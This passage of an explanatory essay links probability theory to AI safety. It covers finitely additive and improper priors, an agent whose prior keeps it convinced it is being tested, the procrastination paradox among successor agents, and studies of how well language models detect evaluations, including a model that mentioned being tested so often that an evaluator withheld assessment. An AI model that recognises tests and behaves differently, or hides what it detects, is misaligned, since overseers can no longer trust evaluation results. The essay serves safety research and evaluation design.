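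Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that the beliefs of a coherent machine must be countably additive. He proves that no merely finitely additive probability on a countably generated algebra is computable. (An algebra is a collection of events closed under complements and finite unions, and it is countably generated if a countable list of events is enough to build it.)

The theorem depends on how a program receives a description of an event. Lopez-Wild describes a set of whole numbers by an endless list of facts, each giving either some numbers in the set or a larger set that contains it. The program must give a first approximation to the set's probability after reading finitely many of these facts. At that point, it may have learned only that the set contains the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Under the de Finetti lottery, the probability is one if the set contains every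 number and zero if it contains nothing above 1,000, so any number the program prints will be badly wrong for one of these two sets. Under the geometric distribution, the first 1,000 numbers have nearly all the probability, so the program can safely print a number close to one.

The result changes if events are described differently. Suppose the events are the finite sets and the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers, and each description begins with which kind of set it is. A short program can then print zero for the finite sets and one for the others. This probability is merely finitely additive and its algebra is countably generated, so the theorem doesn't make every such probability impossible to program. Lopez-Wild defends his choice of description on the ground that it follows from the most common topology for ordered sets.

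The theorem also doesn't cover improper priors. A program can compute the formal posterior for a normal mean in one line of code, as a normal distribution centred on x. A machine can also behave like Dubins's observer without computing a whole prior, just by following a rule that prints "certain of a test" for every episode number.

On a real machine, such a rule would be incoherent even by de Finetti's standard. The machine can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so it can't coherently give a hypothesis probability one half and then become certain of it after every possible input. A programmer could still write such a rule by mistake.

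A proper prior can produce nearly the same behaviour over the data the agent actually sees. Suppose the agent expects a deployment to last a trillion episodes and treats each episode number as equally likely. If it is instead in a test, it gives episode number i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which allows for some long tests. If the agent starts with a probability of one half that it is being tested, that probability is 99.9999% at episode 1,000 and still 99% at episode 100,000. If the real deployment ends there, the agent is at least 99% sure throughout that it is being tested.

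The averaging identity holds for this prior, and the agent would be right about nearly all of the trillion episodes. But it gave a deployed episode only a one in ten million chance of being numbered 100,000 or lower. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a guarantee for agents with a prior over countably many theories. For any δ, the posterior probability of the true theory has at least a 1 − δ chance of never falling below δ times its prior probability. If the prior probability is one half and δ is 5%, this lower limit is 2.5%. The guarantee applies only if the true theory is on the agent's list, and this agent's list did not include a deployment of 100,000 episodes.

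### Agents that leave the button to their successors

AI theorists have found a related failure in work on agents that build their own successors. Fallenstein and Soares explain in *Vingean Reflection* that such an agent needs reliable ways to reason about future versions that may be far more intelligent than it is. One approach uses Paul Christiano's probabilistic logic, in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

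The difficulty appears in an endless sequence of agents, each of which can press a button or leave it to the next. They all want someone to press it eventually, but don't care when. If an agent is certain that one of its successors will press the button, it gains nothing by pressing it now. Every agent can reason this way, so they may never press the button, even though each is certain that a successor will.

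*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that such beliefs can be consistent. A reflective oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose it assigned a probability below one to agent i or a later agent pressing the button. The probability for agent i + 1 and its successors would then also be below one, so agent i would do better to press the button itself. That would make the first probability one, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore assign probability one at every stage, but this doesn't require any agent to press the button. The proof for Christiano's logic is similar.

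These beliefs have the same pattern as the de Finetti lottery, in which some ticket is certain to win although each has probability zero. Countable additivity over the agents would rule them out, because the probability that someone presses the button would be at most the sum of the agents' probabilities, which is zero. The problem disappears with finitely many agents, since the last one has no successor to rely on.

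Here, however, the agents' certainty comes from an endless chain of trust. No agent spreads its belief evenly over an infinite range, and no observation moves its belief in a predictable direction. No finite proof can derive a contradiction from "some agent presses the button" together with "agent 1 does not", "agent 2 does not" and so on. All these statements are true in certain nonstandard models of arithmetic, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. A probability over such models can be countably additive and still give each of these statements probability 1. Countable additivity fails only if we require every agent's number to be an ordinary whole number.

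A forum post on open problems in *Vingean Reflection* reports the same failure in a scheme called Marcello's Waterfall, in which an agent trusts its future self and so puts off its goal forever. The post lists two other schemes that avoid this failure. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a further limit on Christiano's approach. Such a logic can't give positive probability to its own coherence together with an internal statement that it reports its own probabilities accurately.

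### What language models detect about tests

Li and colleagues gave twelve current language models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and asked whether each came from a test. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random deployment transcript. Guessing would give 50%. The scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest.

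The measurements are limited because asking the question may make a model more likely to suspect a test, and a model could conceal what it detects. The ratings also depended on which model wrote the deployment transcript, which explained 11.25% of their variance in one experiment.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations instead of their answers. The classifiers separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 70% at the best layer. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

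Nothing in these results connects the models' awareness of tests with improper or merely finitely additive priors. An agent like Dubins's observer would give every transcript the same rating and have an AUROC of 50%, so these models do respond to evidence. But AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a model that gave every transcript at least a 90% probability of being a test could still score 89%. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, six models classified real deployment transcripts as tests about half the time. This suggests a bias towards suspecting tests, though the wording of the questions may explain the result.

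### Checks a designer can run

A designer who knows the agent's prior can make sure it is proper, which rules out strong inconsistency. Since a very diffuse proper prior can still mislead, she should also simulate data from it and compare them with the data she expects. In the trillion-episode example, most of the simulated deployment episodes would have numbers in the hundreds of billions, and she would see that the prior did not match her plans.

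She can then simulate coverage by generating many data sets for each parameter value that matters for safety and counting how often the agent's confident statements are true. An average over the prior is not enough, because it can hide large errors in a small region. For the household robot, she could fix λ, draw the harm θ from its gamma(2,1) prior, and count how often θ is below 1. In 10,000 simulations, the frequency would be close to 26%, with a standard error of under half a percentage point, while the robot would report 63% every time.

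Another check is to calculate the agent's posterior for each kind of feedback it might receive. Its initial probability should lie between the lowest and highest of these posteriors. The robot with the flat prior on λ fails this test. With the exponential prior, the robot's probability that the harm is below 1 is 42% after no complaints and 0.4% after ten, so feedback can move it in either direction. If no feedback changes the belief, the problem may be the evidence rather than the prior, as when the agent doesn't know how a person's choices relate to her preferences. The agent then needs another source of information.

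A language model has no explicit prior for designers to inspect, so they can only compare its stated probabilities and its behaviour across many simulated cases. Simulations also miss any error that they share with the agent's model. This is one reason to follow Carey's recommendation to make shutdown depend on something easier to verify than an entire prior, such as one small module that designers have checked.
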